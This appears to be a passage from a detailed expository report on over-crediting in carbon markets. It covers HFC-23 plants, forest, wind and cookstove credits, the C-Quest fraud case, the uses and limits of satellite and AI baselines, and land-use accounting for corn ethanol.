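The World Bank defended the CDM projects in 2010. It was not neutral, because a fund it managed had contracted to buy about 130 million credits from two of the Chinese plants. Szabo reports that the Bank said critics had ignored operating conditions and technical capacity, and that plants outside the CDM produced even more HFC-23 per ton of refrigerant. The Bank also argued that credits could not be driving demand, because China's total HCFC-22 output far exceeded that of the CDM plants. It added that no other source of money existed to pay for destroying HFC-23.

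The claim about outside plants relied on a ratio of 3.7 percent. CDM Watch (2010) conceded that this ratio went against its expectation that newer plants would be cleaner. Researchers had inferred the ratio from the amount of HFC-23 in the atmosphere, after subtracting the emissions that industrialized countries reported, and nobody had measured it at a factory. Even if it is correct, it doesn't explain why Changshu Haike's ratio fell when its credits stopped. National output is also weak evidence of what the credited plants would have made without credits. The Bank's argument about money is harder to dismiss, because an unburned ton of HFC-23 does at least as much damage as 11,700 tons of carbon dioxide.

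Munnings and colleagues offer a more careful defense. A plant might receive credits for gas it would never have made, but it might also burn gas for which the rules give it no credit. They estimated both amounts for twelve projects from 2006 to 2013, under three assumptions about how HFC-23 emissions would have developed without the CDM. These are their results for what they consider the most realistic treatment of the incentives, in tons of HFC-23:

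| Assumed path without credits | Credited but not a real cut | Real cut but not credited | Net effect on emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: plants gradually install incinerators anyway | 11,484 | 3,507 | +7,977 |
| Intermediate: modest growth to 2008, then flat | 5,926 | 5,941 | −15 |
| High: continued growth, no incinerators | 187 | 34,187 | −34,000 |

They favour the middle row and conclude that the credits probably had almost no net effect on emissions. The low path is pessimistic about the CDM, because they knew of no plant in a developing country that had installed an incinerator outside the program. But the close balance in the middle row depends on a growth rate that one industry expert suggested.

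This estimate is also hard to reconcile with the plants' behaviour. The uncredited cuts could be large only if plants would have produced more HFC-23 without the CDM than its limits allowed. Yet twelve plants stopped at their HCFC-22 limit, which suggests that they had little reason to make more once the credits ran out. Six others did exceed their limits, and the CDM Methodologies Panel confirms that some plants burned waste without credit, so some reductions did go uncredited. The evidence that credits rewarded the production of unnecessary gas is strong, but the net effect of all the projects remains uncertain. A later estimate that 68 percent of HFC-23 credits represented real reductions falls between the two sides' positions.

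The net effect also depends on the warming factor. Munnings and colleagues compare credits and cuts in tons of HFC-23, which leaves out the difference between the old factor and the newer one. In their middle case, the plants received credits for 41,527 tons, enough to let buyers emit about 486 million tons of carbon dioxide at the old factor of 11,700. The plants actually cut 41,542 tons of HFC-23, equivalent to about 615 million tons of carbon dioxide at the newer factor of 14,800. Valuing the same cuts at the newer factor changes the net effect from almost zero to a gain of nearly 130 million tons.

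### New rules and what followed

In August 2010 the Board held back credits from five projects while it investigated. It also suspended the crediting method that year, according to CDM Watch (2011). A revised method later capped the credited ratio at 1 percent. CDM Watch had asked for 0.2 percent, which it calculated would still make destruction profitable. Critics complained in a press release, *Massive climate subsidies to super greenhouse gas industry to continue* (PR Newswire, 2011), that the revised method exempted plants until their current crediting periods ended.

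The Board also considered letting plants claim 1.2 percent if they burned waste from production lines that could not earn credits. The CDM Methodologies Panel's *Approaches for AM0001* (2011) found that this could give some plants a reason to build an extra line, or to produce more waste on an uncredited one, to qualify. The panel therefore proposed that the uncredited line must already exist and exceed a minimum size.

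Calel (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, a reply to Schneider's article of the same name, argued that better baselines would not solve the problem. In Calel's model, a developer decides whether to start a polluting plant, and the Board then decides whether to issue credits for cleaning it up. Even if the Board knows that the plant exists only because of the credits, refusing them at that point would leave the plant running without an incinerator, so issuing them does less harm. The developer can foresee this, so the Board cannot credibly threaten to refuse. Repeating the game doesn't help, because the developer has no reason to back down.

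The revised method shows that the Board could reduce payments, but regulators on the buying side went further and banned the credits. In June 2011, *Commission Regulation (EU) No 550/2011* (2011) banned HFC-23 credits from the EU's carbon market starting in January 2013, with a short grace period for 2012 emissions. It cited the incentive to keep HCFC-22 output at the maximum the method allowed, and argued that the plants had already earned enough to pay for destruction themselves. New Zealand also banned the credits.

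Refusing to buy the credits ended the incentive to make extra gas, but it also removed the payment for burning the rest. Munnings and colleagues cite an estimate that the CDM plants would release about 112 million tons of carbon dioxide equivalent a year if they stopped burning HFC-23. China offered subsidies to plants already in the scheme. Even so, atmospheric measurements showed that global HFC-23 emissions reached a record high in 2018. Governments had meanwhile turned to direct regulation by amending the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, in 2016. Since 2020, countries that have ratified the amendment have had to destroy HFC-23 as far as practicable, with or without carbon credits.

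## Counterfactual baselines: carbon credits and AI measurement

An HFC-23 plant that wanted extra credits had to make extra gas. A forest project can earn extra credits while nothing changes in the forest, because its credits depend mostly on a forecast of what people would have cleared without it. The basic crediting formula is the same in both cases:

credits = baseline emissions − project emissions − leakage

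Leakage means emissions that a project shifts elsewhere, for example when farmers who can no longer clear a protected forest clear the land beside it instead.

### How a forecast becomes credits

Suppose a developer predicts that people would clear 1,000 hectares of a forest over ten years if nobody protected it, when they would actually have cleared only 200. After the developer hires guards, people clear 150 hectares inside the forest and 10 hectares outside it that they would otherwise have left alone. Each cleared hectare releases 400 tons of carbon dioxide.

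- Credits issued: (1,000 − 150 − 10) × 400 = 336,000
- Real reduction: (200 − 150 − 10) × 400 = 16,000 tons

Fewer than 5 percent of the credits represent a real emissions cut. If buyers use all of them to justify their own emissions, the atmosphere ends up with 320,000 more tons than if the project had never existed.

The guards protected some forest but hardly affected the developer's income. Without them, people would have cleared 200 hectares and the project would still have earned (1,000 − 200) × 400 = 320,000 credits. Hiring guards added 16,000 credits, while raising the forecast by 5 percent, to 1,050 hectares, would have added 20,000.

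Much smaller errors also matter, because the credits are based on the difference between two large numbers, the forecast clearing and the actual clearing. If people would have cleared 1,000 hectares without the project, but the forecast is 1,100 and the project limits clearing to 900, the 10 percent error in the baseline doubles the credits, from 100 hectares' worth to 200.

Additionality is the condition that a reduction would not have happened without the credit payment. A landowner who never meant to cut any trees can show an intact forest without having reduced emissions. In the formula, this is a baseline error, because a correct baseline would already have included the intact forest.

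Nobody can check a baseline by observation, because once a project starts, the same forest without the project no longer exists. The CFTC, which regulates commodity derivatives in the United States, defined a baseline in 2024 guidance as a "predicted or assumed outcome". Developers of forest projects have typically extrapolated the previous decade's deforestation in a reference area and used the result for ten years. Thales West, a researcher who used to develop and audit such projects, told Mongabay that different algorithms can give very different baselines, and that developers have an interest in claiming the largest possible impact. Buyers have little reason to object, since a credit counts as one ton on their books whether or not it is real, and the developer pays the auditor. A high baseline harms people exposed to a warmer climate, who take no part in the sale.

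### How many credits were real

Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024) made the broadest attempt to answer this question in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*. They filtered 64,993 studies with a machine learning tool and added relevant ones that the tool had missed. They kept only experiments and studies with a credible comparison, such as similar land outside a project or the same factory before it could earn credits. This left 14 studies covering 2,346 projects, and 51 studies of similar measures that had not earned credits, which they used as background.

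For each type of project they calculated the real reductions as a share of the credits issued.

| Project type | Share of credits that were real | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Wind power (China) | 0% | Similar wind farms went ahead without credits |
| Improved forest management (US) | 0% | Owners enrolled land that already held more carbon than the baseline |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% | Projects overstated stove use and fuel savings |
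| SF₆ destruction | 16% | Plants produced extra waste gas |
| Avoided deforestation | 25% | Forecasts of clearing were too high |
| HFC-23 destruction | 68% | Plants produced extra waste gas |

Overall, Probst and colleagues estimate that less than 16 percent of the credits represented real reductions. Of the 972 million credits they analyzed, 812 million probably did not (these rounded totals put the real share slightly above 16 percent). The analysis covers about a fifth of all the credits that the main schemes had issued.

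The two zeros lower the overall share, because the review counts a finding of no statistically significant reduction as no reduction at all. Other choices raise the share. For instance, several of the studies ignore leakage, and the forest figure is based on developers' estimates of carbon per hectare, accepted without checking. Some of the review's co-authors, including West and Lambert Schneider, also wrote studies that it relies on, so it is not a fully independent check on their work.

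Wind projects can fail the test of additionality even though their turbines exist and their electricity is easy to meter. A study of 2,051 Chinese wind projects found no significant evidence that the 1,494 with CDM funding were less profitable than those built without it. Income from credits is usually small next to income from electricity, so it rarely decides whether a bank will finance a wind farm.

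Much of the trouble with cookstove projects is in measurement. The projects give households stoves that burn less wood, then estimate the savings from occasional surveys, in which people may say what they think the developer wants to hear. In one randomized trial in India, researchers gave new stoves to 96 of 187 households and found no significant effect on wood use. Forty percent of the households with a new stove also kept using the old one. A larger study recalculated the savings of 51 projects and estimated that 10.9 percent of the claimed savings were real. The method with the lowest risk of over-crediting metered stove or fuel use directly.

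### The dispute over forest projects

*Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known evaluation of forest credits. It examined REDD+ projects, which pay for reducing deforestation and forest degradation, in six countries. Verra, the largest carbon credit certifier, had approved the projects.

The researchers replaced each developer's forecast with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of real places outside the project. Let *d*(*t*) be the clearing in the project area in year *t*, and *d*ⱼ(*t*) the clearing in control area *j*. An algorithm picks weights *w*ⱼ so that *w*₁*d*₁(*t*) + *w*₂*d*₂(*t*) + … follows *d*(*t*) closely in the years before the project starts. In later years, the same weighted sum is the baseline, and the project's effect is the gap between it and *d*(*t*). Unlike a forecast, this baseline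 adjusts to events. If crop prices collapse and clearing slows across the country, it slows in the control areas too, which lowers the baseline.

Only six of 26 project sites, most of the six in Peru, showed evidence of reduced deforestation. For the 18 projects with enough public data, developers had expected to generate up to 89 million credits by 2020. With the synthetic controls as baselines, about 5.5 million of these, or 6.2 percent, would have been real (6.1 percent in the version *Science* published). Buyers had already used at least 14.6 million credits from these projects to offset their emissions.

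Verra objected that the controls relied on too few characteristics and included places that faced no serious threat of deforestation. Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023), in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, developed this criticism in detail and called for the study to be retracted or heavily revised. Several of them work for a satellite mapping company and one sat on a Verra advisory group, so they are not disinterested either.

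Mitchard and colleagues argue, in part, that West and colleagues miscalculated the share of credits backed by real reductions. West and colleagues compared real reductions with the credits that developers had expected, rather than the roughly 65 million that the projects had issued, and made an error when converting hectares to tons. According to Mitchard and colleagues, correcting both raises the share from 6.1 to 9.8 percent.

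Another objection is that satellite data can understate how much forest a project saved. Suppose a forest-loss map detects a fraction *R*₁ of real clearing and wrongly marks a fraction *R*₂ of intact forest as cleared. If both rates are the same inside and outside the project, the map shows only (*R*₁ − *R*₂) of the true difference in clearing between the two areas. In the wet tropics the map's makers give rates of 0.83 and 0.002, so a project that saved 100 hectares would appear to have saved about 83. In drier parts of Africa, one study implies rates of 0.19 and 0.08, and the same project would appear to have saved 11. The correction for wet forests would bring the overall share to only about 12 percent. The correction for dry forests could reverse the conclusion about projects in Tanzania and Zambia, but it doesn't apply to those in Peru or Colombia.

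The criticism of the controls is harder to answer. For one rainforest project in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, three of the four control areas were mostly savanna. The project existed to stop logging in a concession, but none of the control areas contained one, so they could not show what logging would have done to the forest. Results also changed with the choice of controls. One Colombian project had 7,000 hectares less clearing than its control when the researchers first filtered for areas with similar clearing nearby, but 2,500 hectares more when Mitchard and colleagues removed that filter. Under stricter tests of how well the controls matched the project areas before the projects began, 24 of 30 failed.

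These faults are good reasons to distrust the estimate for any single project, but they do not show that the developers' own baselines were right. Researchers using a different method also found those baselines too high. Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues compared small patches of forest inside projects with matched patches outside, as Mitchard and colleagues recommend. They found that the projects had cut deforestation by 47 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 24 to 68 percent), according to *Effectiveness of Carbon Pricing and Compensation Instruments* (2025), a review of earlier research. But Probst and colleagues calculate from Guizar-Coutiño's results that only 42 percent of the credits were real.

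Both research teams examined 26 of the same projects. On these, West's estimates average 10.5 percent and Guizar-Coutiño's 18.5 percent, with a correlation of only 0.4. Two careful teams can thus rank the same projects quite differently while agreeing that most of the credits did not represent real emissions reductions.

Mitchard also complained that West had studied only a non-random quarter of Verra's forest projects, and later work has addressed this by widening the sample. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2025) evaluated 52 projects in 12 countries in *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting*. Down To Earth's *Only 19% of REDD+ tropical forest offsets meet targets* reports that fewer than one in five achieved what they had claimed. Asianet Newsable reports that 35 million of 228 million credits were real, about 15 percent, while Eos reports that the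 researchers could verify 13.2 percent. But Tang and colleagues also used synthetic controls, so their results could share some of the weaknesses that Mitchard and colleagues identified.

The preprint *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (2025) combines six independent evaluations of 44 projects and also starts from substantial over-issuance. The University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests* describes research that found credits oversold about tenfold, although many projects had slowed deforestation. Julia Jones, one of the researchers, said that "'bad credits' do not necessarily mean 'bad projects'". In the invented forest, for example, the guards reduced clearing by a quarter, but over 95 percent of the credits still represented no avoided emissions. Some of the researchers behind the critical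 studies want to keep the scheme. According to iDiv, the German biodiversity centre where one of Tang's co-authors works, the team wants to fix REDD+ so that every credited ton is real.

### Over-crediting within the rules, and fraud

West and colleagues could not tell how much honest error and how much gaming contributed to the high forest baselines. They suggest that some developers extrapolated alarming trends that no longer held, that ten-year baselines discouraged corrections, and that some developers may have inflated their baselines to sell more credits. All of this could happen without a developer making a false statement to the certifier.

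UN approval has not ended such disputes. The first credits under Article 6.4 of the Paris Agreement, the successor to the CDM, came from a cookstove project in Myanmar. In June 2026, Das's *First UN carbon credits under Paris Agreement face scrutiny* reported claims that the project had greatly overstated its emissions cuts. The Straits Times' *UN-approved carbon credit project in Myanmar under fire* (2026) adds that fighting in the area and remote audits make the results hard to check. The UN is due to consider the complaints in February 2027. I am Renew's *Korean Utilities Have 6.4 Million Tonnes of Risky Cookstove Credits* (2026) reports that a UN body has marked one cookstove project down by about 40 percent, and that a European watchdog thinks the true figure is far lower.

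The US criminal case over cookstove credits concerns allegedly falsified survey data. On October 2, 2024, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed charges against Kenneth Newcombe, former chief executive of the developer C-Quest Capital (CQC), and Tridip Goswami, who had run its carbon accounting. *U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges In Multi-Year Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, describes the allegations. In August 2021, surveys in Malawi and Zambia showed about half the emissions cuts the company had expected. Prosecutors say that Newcombe called this "a disaster for us", and that the executives agreed to alter the results and have an outsider fill in false survey forms. They also say that employees repaired or rebuilt broken and missing stoves in the survey samples, then reported them as working.

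Both men face charges of wire fraud, commodities fraud and conspiracy. Newcombe also faces securities fraud charges over an investor's agreement to put up to $250 million into the company. Jason Steele, the former chief operating officer, pleaded guilty to three conspiracy charges and is cooperating. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, which had itself reported the misconduct. Newcombe's spokesperson denied the charges, according to OPIS's *US Attorneys Unseal Criminal Fraud Charges Against Former CQC Executives*.

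The CFTC brought a parallel civil case. Its *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2024) alleges that Newcombe gave false information to outside reviewers as well as to the credit registry. The company settled with the CFTC, admitting the regulator's findings and agreeing to cancel or retire credits (CFTC, 2024). By January 2026, the CFTC had withdrawn its guidance on carbon credit derivatives, which contained its definition of a baseline, according to K&L Gates' *Carbon Quarterly* (2026).

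The criminal case still appears to be awaiting trial, and both defendants are presumed innocent. A judge postponed it in December 2024 while Newcombe had cancer treatment (Carbon Pulse, *Poor health of former CQC executive Newcombe delays US fraud trial*, 2024). The company filed for liquidation two months later (Archer, *Carbon Project Investor C-Quest Hits Ch. 7*, 2025). In August 2025 the judge turned down a government request to move faster (Quantum Commodity Intelligence, *Judge declines US govt. request to speed up C-Quest case*, 2025). No news of a verdict or dismissal has followed, and the Climate Litigation Database's *United States v. Newcombe* lists nothing after the indictment.

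Prosecutors allege that C-Quest received credits for reductions that it had not achieved under the certifier's own formula. The case does not address whether that formula gives the right answer for the climate. If the company had submitted its real surveys, it would have earned about half as many credits on those projects and committed no fraud, but the 51-project study suggests that most of the remaining credits might still have been empty. Keating reported in *Verra cancels five million 'overissued' cookstove credits listed by C-Quest Capital* that Verra cancelled five million C-Quest credits. Probst and colleagues estimate that 812 million credits are empty, more than 160 times as many. Undetected fraud may account for some of those, but the reasons they identify are mostly lenient methods and who chooses to take part.

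### What satellites and AI can correct

AI can replace several of the numbers that developers used to supply themselves, including the carbon in each hectare. To make a biomass map, researchers train a machine learning model on places where people have measured the trees or a laser has measured the forest's height. The model learns how those measurements relate to satellite images and radar, then estimates the carbon everywhere else. This takes away a developer's freedom to pick a convenient figure. That freedom has mattered, since a study of 12 forest projects found that the projects' carbon estimates were 23 to 30 percent above values in the scientific literature.

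The maps also contain errors. Satellite signals change little once a forest is very dense, so a model tends to underestimate the densest forests and overestimate sparse ones. Changes in equipment can also look like changes in the forest. Mitchard and colleagues point out that the map West used became more sensitive to small clearings after 2012. Two areas could look identical until then, and afterwards one would seem to deteriorate because the satellites had begun to detect damage that was already there. If that area is the control, the project earns credits for a difference caused by better detection.

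Matched control areas also remove a different error, which comes from outdated forecasts. In Brazil, government policy sharply reduced Amazon deforestation between 2004 and 2012, but projects there kept baselines based on the earlier years, when deforestation was higher. A crediting scheme can avoid this by recalculating the baseline every year from what happens in the control areas, which West and colleagues call a dynamic baseline. In the invented forest, a baseline from good controls would be about 200 hectares of clearing instead of 1,000, and the project would earn 16,000 credits instead of 336,000. However, developers cannot know in advance how many credits they will have to sell, which makes it harder to borrow money for guards.

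Even an annual baseline depends on finding comparable places, and West and colleagues warn that suitable control areas may not last as long as a long project. Leakage can also distort the comparison. If farmers leave the project forest and clear land in a control area instead, baseline deforestation rises and the project earns credits for clearing that it displaced.

Companies such as Sylvera and BeZero Carbon combine satellite data, comparisons with other land and analysis of project documents into automated ratings for buyers of carbon credits. Raters that the developer does not pay can expose an implausible baseline, and software makes it easy to apply the same tests to hundreds of projects. But raters, like developers, cannot observe what would have happened to the forest without the project, so they can only compare their ratings with other estimates.

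How much AI can help depends on whether the uncertain quantity can be observed. Stove use can be, so a sensor can replace a survey, and falsifying the data then requires tampering with the sensor. Forest clearing and tree height can also be observed. Satellite images cannot show what a Chinese bank would have decided about a wind farm without credits, because it never had to make that decision.

### Choosing sites where the model is wrong

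A baseline model can be right on average across a country and still over-credit the projects that join. Suppose a model predicts forest clearing at 100 possible sites. Its errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 50 hectares, and a project at any site would save 40 hectares. If developers chose sites at random, the credits would be correct on average. But if one developer knew where the model was wrong and enrolled the ten sites with the largest overestimates, those overestimates would average about 87 hectares. Each project would then earn credits for about 127 hectares, more than three times what it saves.

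The developer doesn't need to know the errors exactly. With private information that has a correlation of only 0.5 with them, the ten chosen sites would still earn about twice the credits they should. Landowners often have such information. They know, for example, that a buyer has pulled out or that the soil is poor, while the model's data show only a forest near a road. This can happen without anyone intending to cheat. An owner with no plans to clear the forest loses nothing by promising not to, so the offer appeals most to owners whose promises do the least to prevent clearing, a problem economists call adverse selection.

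Researchers have observed this in forest credits under California's rules, where the baseline is a simple formula, often the average carbon per hectare for that type of forest in the region. One study of 90 projects across the United States, which Probst and colleagues include, found that the enrolled land had been harvested less than average for decades before the projects began. It therefore held more carbon than the baseline from the start, and its owners could earn credits without changing how they managed it. Another analysis, of 72 projects, also found systematic over-crediting from adverse selection. These studies do not establish whether the owners searched for favourable land or merely accepted a good offer, but either would lead to over-crediting.

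The same behaviour is only inferred for AI-built maps and matched controls, because none of these evaluations documents a developer who studied such a model and picked sites where it was wrong. West and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately degrade a control area to make a project look better, but they report no case of it. The inference is still strong, because the Californian result needed only a public baseline, owners who knew their own land, and freedom to choose whether to join. A more accurate model leaves smaller errors to exploit. Publishing the model lets outsiders find its faults, but it also lets developers run it on every site they might buy.

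West and colleagues suggest that governments, rather than developers, set baselines for a whole province or country. Verra moved in this direction in 2023 with a method that estimates expected clearing for a whole region and divides it among projects using a map of deforestation risk. Developers no longer write their own forecasts under this method, but they can still choose where to work. The map's regional total can be exactly right even if it overstates the risk on some parcels and understates it on others. Developers can then enrol the parcels where risk is overstated and leave out the rest, so the errors don't cancel. The errors would cancel if the scheme credited the province as a whole based on its total clearing, because developers could not leave any parcels out.

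## System boundaries: biofuels and land-use change

Crediting a whole province widens the area in which someone counts the clearing. Farmers can still cross the provincial border, though, and every carbon account has a border somewhere. For a fuel, it is the system boundary (or life-cycle boundary), the list of activities whose emissions count towards the fuel's score:

carbon intensity = emissions from everything inside the boundary ÷ energy in the fuel

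Emissions from fuels are usually measured in grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per megajoule (g/MJ). For corn ethanol, the main biofuel in the United States, the system boundary normally includes fertilizer production, farm machinery, the distillery and transport. Carbon dioxide from burning the ethanol usually counts as zero because the corn took the same carbon out of the air as it grew. But if farmers would have grown that corn anyway for food or animal feed, turning it into fuel takes no extra carbon out of the air, and somebody has to grow a replacement.

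The table shows how ethanol's score changes when the boundary expands to include the land for that replacement. It starts from a 2010 projection by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The last row substitutes a later estimate of land conversion inside the United States, from *Environmental outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard* (Lark, Hendricks and colleagues, 2022).

| What the score includes | Corn ethanol, g/MJ | Compared with gasoline (93.1 g/MJ) |
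|---|---|---|
| Everything except land-use change | 46.9 | 49.6% lower |
| Land-use change too, as EPA estimated it | 73.2 | 21.4% lower |
| The same, with Lark's estimate for US land | 115.7 | 24.3% higher |

The first two rows describe the same farming and distilling, and the difference between them is leakage. Within the narrow boundary, ethanol saves 93.1 − 46.9 = 46.2 g/MJ. EPA estimates that land-use change adds back 26.3 g/MJ, so leakage is 57 percent of the saving. With Lark's estimate, it is 149 percent. Leakage above 100 percent means that the fuel is worse for the climate than gasoline.

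### From a fuel mandate to plowed grassland

The Renewable Fuel Standard, which Congress created in 2005 and greatly expanded in 2007, requires companies to blend set volumes of biofuel into the country's transport fuel. Corn ethanol has met about 87 percent of the requirement. Ordinary biofuels must emit at least 20 percent less greenhouse gas than gasoline, and EPA projected that corn ethanol would only just meet this threshold. EPA's *Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program* (2026) sets the standards for 2026 and 2027.

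A corn ethanol mandate can release soil carbon even on farms that sell nothing to a distillery. Distilleries buy more corn, which raises its price. Some farmers respond by planting corn every year instead of alternating it with soybeans, which makes soybeans scarcer and more expensive. Others plow up pasture, or keep farming poor fields that they would otherwise have let return to grass. Plowing exposes organic matter in the soil to microbes, which turn much of it into carbon dioxide over the following decades. Higher prices may also lead farmers abroad to clear forest. This is called indirect land-use change, and it does not appear in distillers' own records.

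Searchinger and colleagues published the first widely noticed estimate in *Science* in 2008. Using a model of world agriculture, they calculated that corn ethanol would nearly double emissions over 30 years, whereas earlier accounts had estimated a 20 percent saving. Their treatment of soil was simple, assuming that grassland loses a quarter of its soil carbon when farmers convert it to crops.

Lark and colleagues were able to study the policy after the fact. They compared actual prices and land use from 2008 to 2016 with a modelled history in which Congress never passed the 2007 expansion. They attribute an extra 5.5 billion gallons of ethanol a year to that expansion. They estimated its effect on prices with a statistical model of crop markets, and its effect on planting and plowing from records of how farmers had responded to earlier price changes, including the crop histories of 3.6 million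 fields. They then used soil and water models to estimate the environmental damage.

They found that the expansion raised corn prices by about 31 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 5 to 70 percent). Farmers planted 2.8 million more hectares of corn each year, and total cropland was 2.1 million hectares larger than it would have been without the expansion. The extra cropland released 320 million tons of carbon dioxide equivalent and prevented abandoned fields from absorbing another 77 million.

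To turn this one-time loss into a fuel score, Lark and colleagues followed EPA's practice of spreading it over 30 years:

- 397.7 million tons ÷ 30 years ÷ 20.8 billion liters a year = 637 grams per liter
- 637 grams per liter ÷ 21.46 MJ per liter = 29.7 g/MJ

Nitrous oxide from the extra fertilizer adds 9.0 g/MJ to the 29.7 g/MJ from land-use change, for a total of 38.7 g/MJ. EPA had expected US land-use change to save 3.8 g/MJ. Spreading the land-use emissions over 30 years is a convention, much like the time horizon in a warming factor. Spread over 20 years, they would be about 44.6 g/MJ.

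Lark and colleagues call their results a lower bound because they studied only the United States, and the mandate probably caused land conversion abroad too. Even for the United States, they left out emissions from making the extra fertilizer. But they describe the new scores as partial revisions, because they replaced one number in existing emissions accounts, and they recommend a full reanalysis.

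Even perfect carbon accounting would have left out the damage to water. The expansion increased the amount of nitrate seeping below crop roots, from where it can reach wells, by 5.3 percent. It also increased phosphorus runoff, which feeds algal blooms, by 3.2 percent and soil erosion by 4.7 percent. Counting nitrate would require another term in the objective, because widening the boundary only adds more sources of the pollutant already being counted.

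### Where the critics are right

A month after the study was published, Taheripour, Mueller and colleagues objected to almost every step of its analysis in *Comments on “Environmental Outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard”*. Two of them work at Argonne National Laboratory, which develops GREET, a life-cycle model that estimates much lower emissions for ethanol. Lark, Hendricks and colleagues rejected all the objections in *Reply to Taheripour et al.* (2022). The US Department of Agriculture joined the critics that December with its *Review of Recent PNAS Publication on GHG Impacts of Corn Ethanol* (2022). Lark's team had already written its replies, which cover many of the same points.

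Taheripour and colleagues argue that the ethanol needed no new land. By their calculation, the extra ethanol took 10.9 million acres of corn, but rising yields freed 9.6 million acres, and the leftover grain that distilleries sell as animal feed freed another 5.5 million. Lark and colleagues answer that yields might have risen just as much without the mandate. This is a good answer, because the right comparison is with a baseline in which farmers had the same yields but less demand for corn, and so would have farmed less land.

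The critics also say the mandate did not cause all the extra ethanol, because high oil prices and a ban on MTBE, a rival fuel additive, raised demand as well. Lark and colleagues say that their baseline already includes the ethanol that replaced MTBE, and that ethanol was not cheap enough to spread further on its own. This dispute matters much more for judging the law than for scoring the fuel, since a gallon of ethanol needs the same corn whatever the reason for making it.

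Taheripour and colleagues also object that the study took its price effect from 2006 to 2010, when crop prices were rising steeply, and applied it to later years when they fell. Lark, Hendricks and colleagues' *Reply to Falconi et al.* (2022), which answers different critics, reports that a method not tied to any particular period gives an identical result. It adds that the study's price and land estimates both fall within the range of other studies, and that the disagreement is mostly about how much carbon each converted hectare loses.

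Most of the new cropland in the study came from the Conservation Reserve Program, which pays farmers to keep fields under grass for 10 to 15 years. USDA notes that administrators set enrollment independently of the fuel mandate. Taheripour and colleagues add that the program shrank because Congress cut its funding. Lark's model accounts for contract lengths and sign-up dates, but the replies do not address the funding cut. Some of the land the study attributes to ethanol may therefore have left the program anyway.

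Taheripour and colleagues also concluded from aerial photographs of two counties that many fields on Lark's map of new cropland had been idle for less than ten years. Such fields would have had little time to build up carbon. Lark and colleagues reply that they took the amount of converted land from a USDA land survey and used the satellite map only to determine what that land was like. This settles the objection about acreage, but the map still influenced the carbon estimate.

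USDA's strongest argument against that estimate is that a field returning to crops cannot lose more carbon than it gained under grass. Lark's figures imply that each plowed acre released 72.7 tons of carbon dioxide. To gain that much in 15 years, an acre would have had to absorb 4.85 tons a year, while USDA's own model gives about 0.4. Even 30 years under grass would require 2.42 tons a year. USDA attributes the gap to a formula that represents long-established grassland, and notes that over a quarter of the measurements behind it come from two Canadian studies in colder places. Taheripour and colleagues compared the formula with field measurements and found that it could overstate losses by a factor of two to eight.

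Lark and colleagues respond that many grasslands in the formula's underlying data had been farmland, some of them only four years earlier. They had warned in 2019 that the formula might overestimate losses on such land, but say they changed their minds after looking more closely at those data. They also criticize the alternative, GREET, because it predicts that soil gains carbon when farmers plow land that alternates between crops and pasture, which contradicts nearly all field observations. Both sides agree that measurements from conservation land are scarce. Lark's figure for carbon loss is probably too high, but nobody can say by how much without measurements taken before and after plowing.

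The nitrous oxide is a smaller problem. Taheripour and colleagues say that Lark's team counted it twice, since life-cycle models already include emissions from fertilizer. The reply shows that EPA's account used average fertilizer rates for farming and counted the effect of new cropland separately, so replacing the new-cropland figure does not count anything twice. But Lark and colleagues added the same 9.0 g/MJ to GREET's score, and the reply does not show that GREET also separates the two.

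The next table applies the critics' corrections to Lark's result. The last two rows remove all the nitrous oxide and divide all the lost carbon by two or eight, which is generous to the critics.

| Estimate of US land-use change | Ethanol against gasoline, EPA's figures for the rest | Ethanol against gasoline, GREET's figures for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Each model's own | −21.4% | −42.4% |
| Lark and colleagues | +24.3% | −3.0% |
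| Lark, carbon loss halved, no nitrous oxide | −1.3% | −28.6% |
| Lark, carbon loss divided by eight, no nitrous oxide | −13.3% | −40.6% |

Ethanol misses the legal 20 percent saving under EPA's figures even after the largest correction, but meets it under GREET's after either correction. Nearly all the difference between the columns comes from emissions from land conversion abroad, which are 30.1 g/MJ in EPA's figures and 5.4 in GREET's. Lark and colleagues did not study foreign land, so resolving the dispute over American soil would still leave ethanol's score in doubt.

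Taheripour and colleagues also think the boundary should include the farm emissions avoided when grain becomes expensive and people and livestock consume less of it. Crediting ethanol with these savings is consistent as carbon accounting but troubling as an objective, because the score has no term for hunger, so a fuel would score better the more it reduced what people eat.

### Congress redraws the boundary

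American producers of low-carbon fuel can claim a tax credit called 45Z, after its section of the tax code. For those who meet rules on wages and apprenticeships, and before any adjustment for inflation, the formula is

credit per gallon = $1.00 × (50 − *R*) ÷ 50

where *R* is the fuel's carbon intensity in kilograms per million British thermal units (1 g/MJ equals 1.055 of these units). The tax authorities round the fraction to the nearest tenth. A fuel with an *R* above 50 earns nothing.

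In July 2025, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act ordered the government to leave indirect land-use change out of *R* for fuel made after 2025. The change first appeared in the June 12, 2026 release of the Energy Department's model for calculating *R*, a version of GREET (KPMG, *DOE releases revised 45ZCF-GREET model used in computing clean fuel production credit*, 2026). The official rate table for 2026 is in an IRS notice that took effect on September 8, *Section 45Z Clean Fuel Production Credit; Emissions Rates* (2026). The table lists the eligible fuels without giving any rates and, for nearly all of them, sends producers to the model, so whoever revises the model also changes the tax credit.

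The U.S. Department of Energy's *Guidelines To Determine Life Cycle Greenhouse Gas Emissions of Clean Transportation Fuel* (2026) still estimates the emissions from land-use change that the law excludes, at 5.75 g/MJ for corn ethanol and 13.57 g/MJ for renewable diesel from soybean oil. Higher crop prices change the amount of farmland, but they also change livestock numbers and the choice of other crops. The model continues to count the last two effects, which total −1.17 g/MJ for corn ethanol. Corn ethanol's score therefore includes a small emissions reduction from the response of farm markets but omits the larger increase from land-use change.

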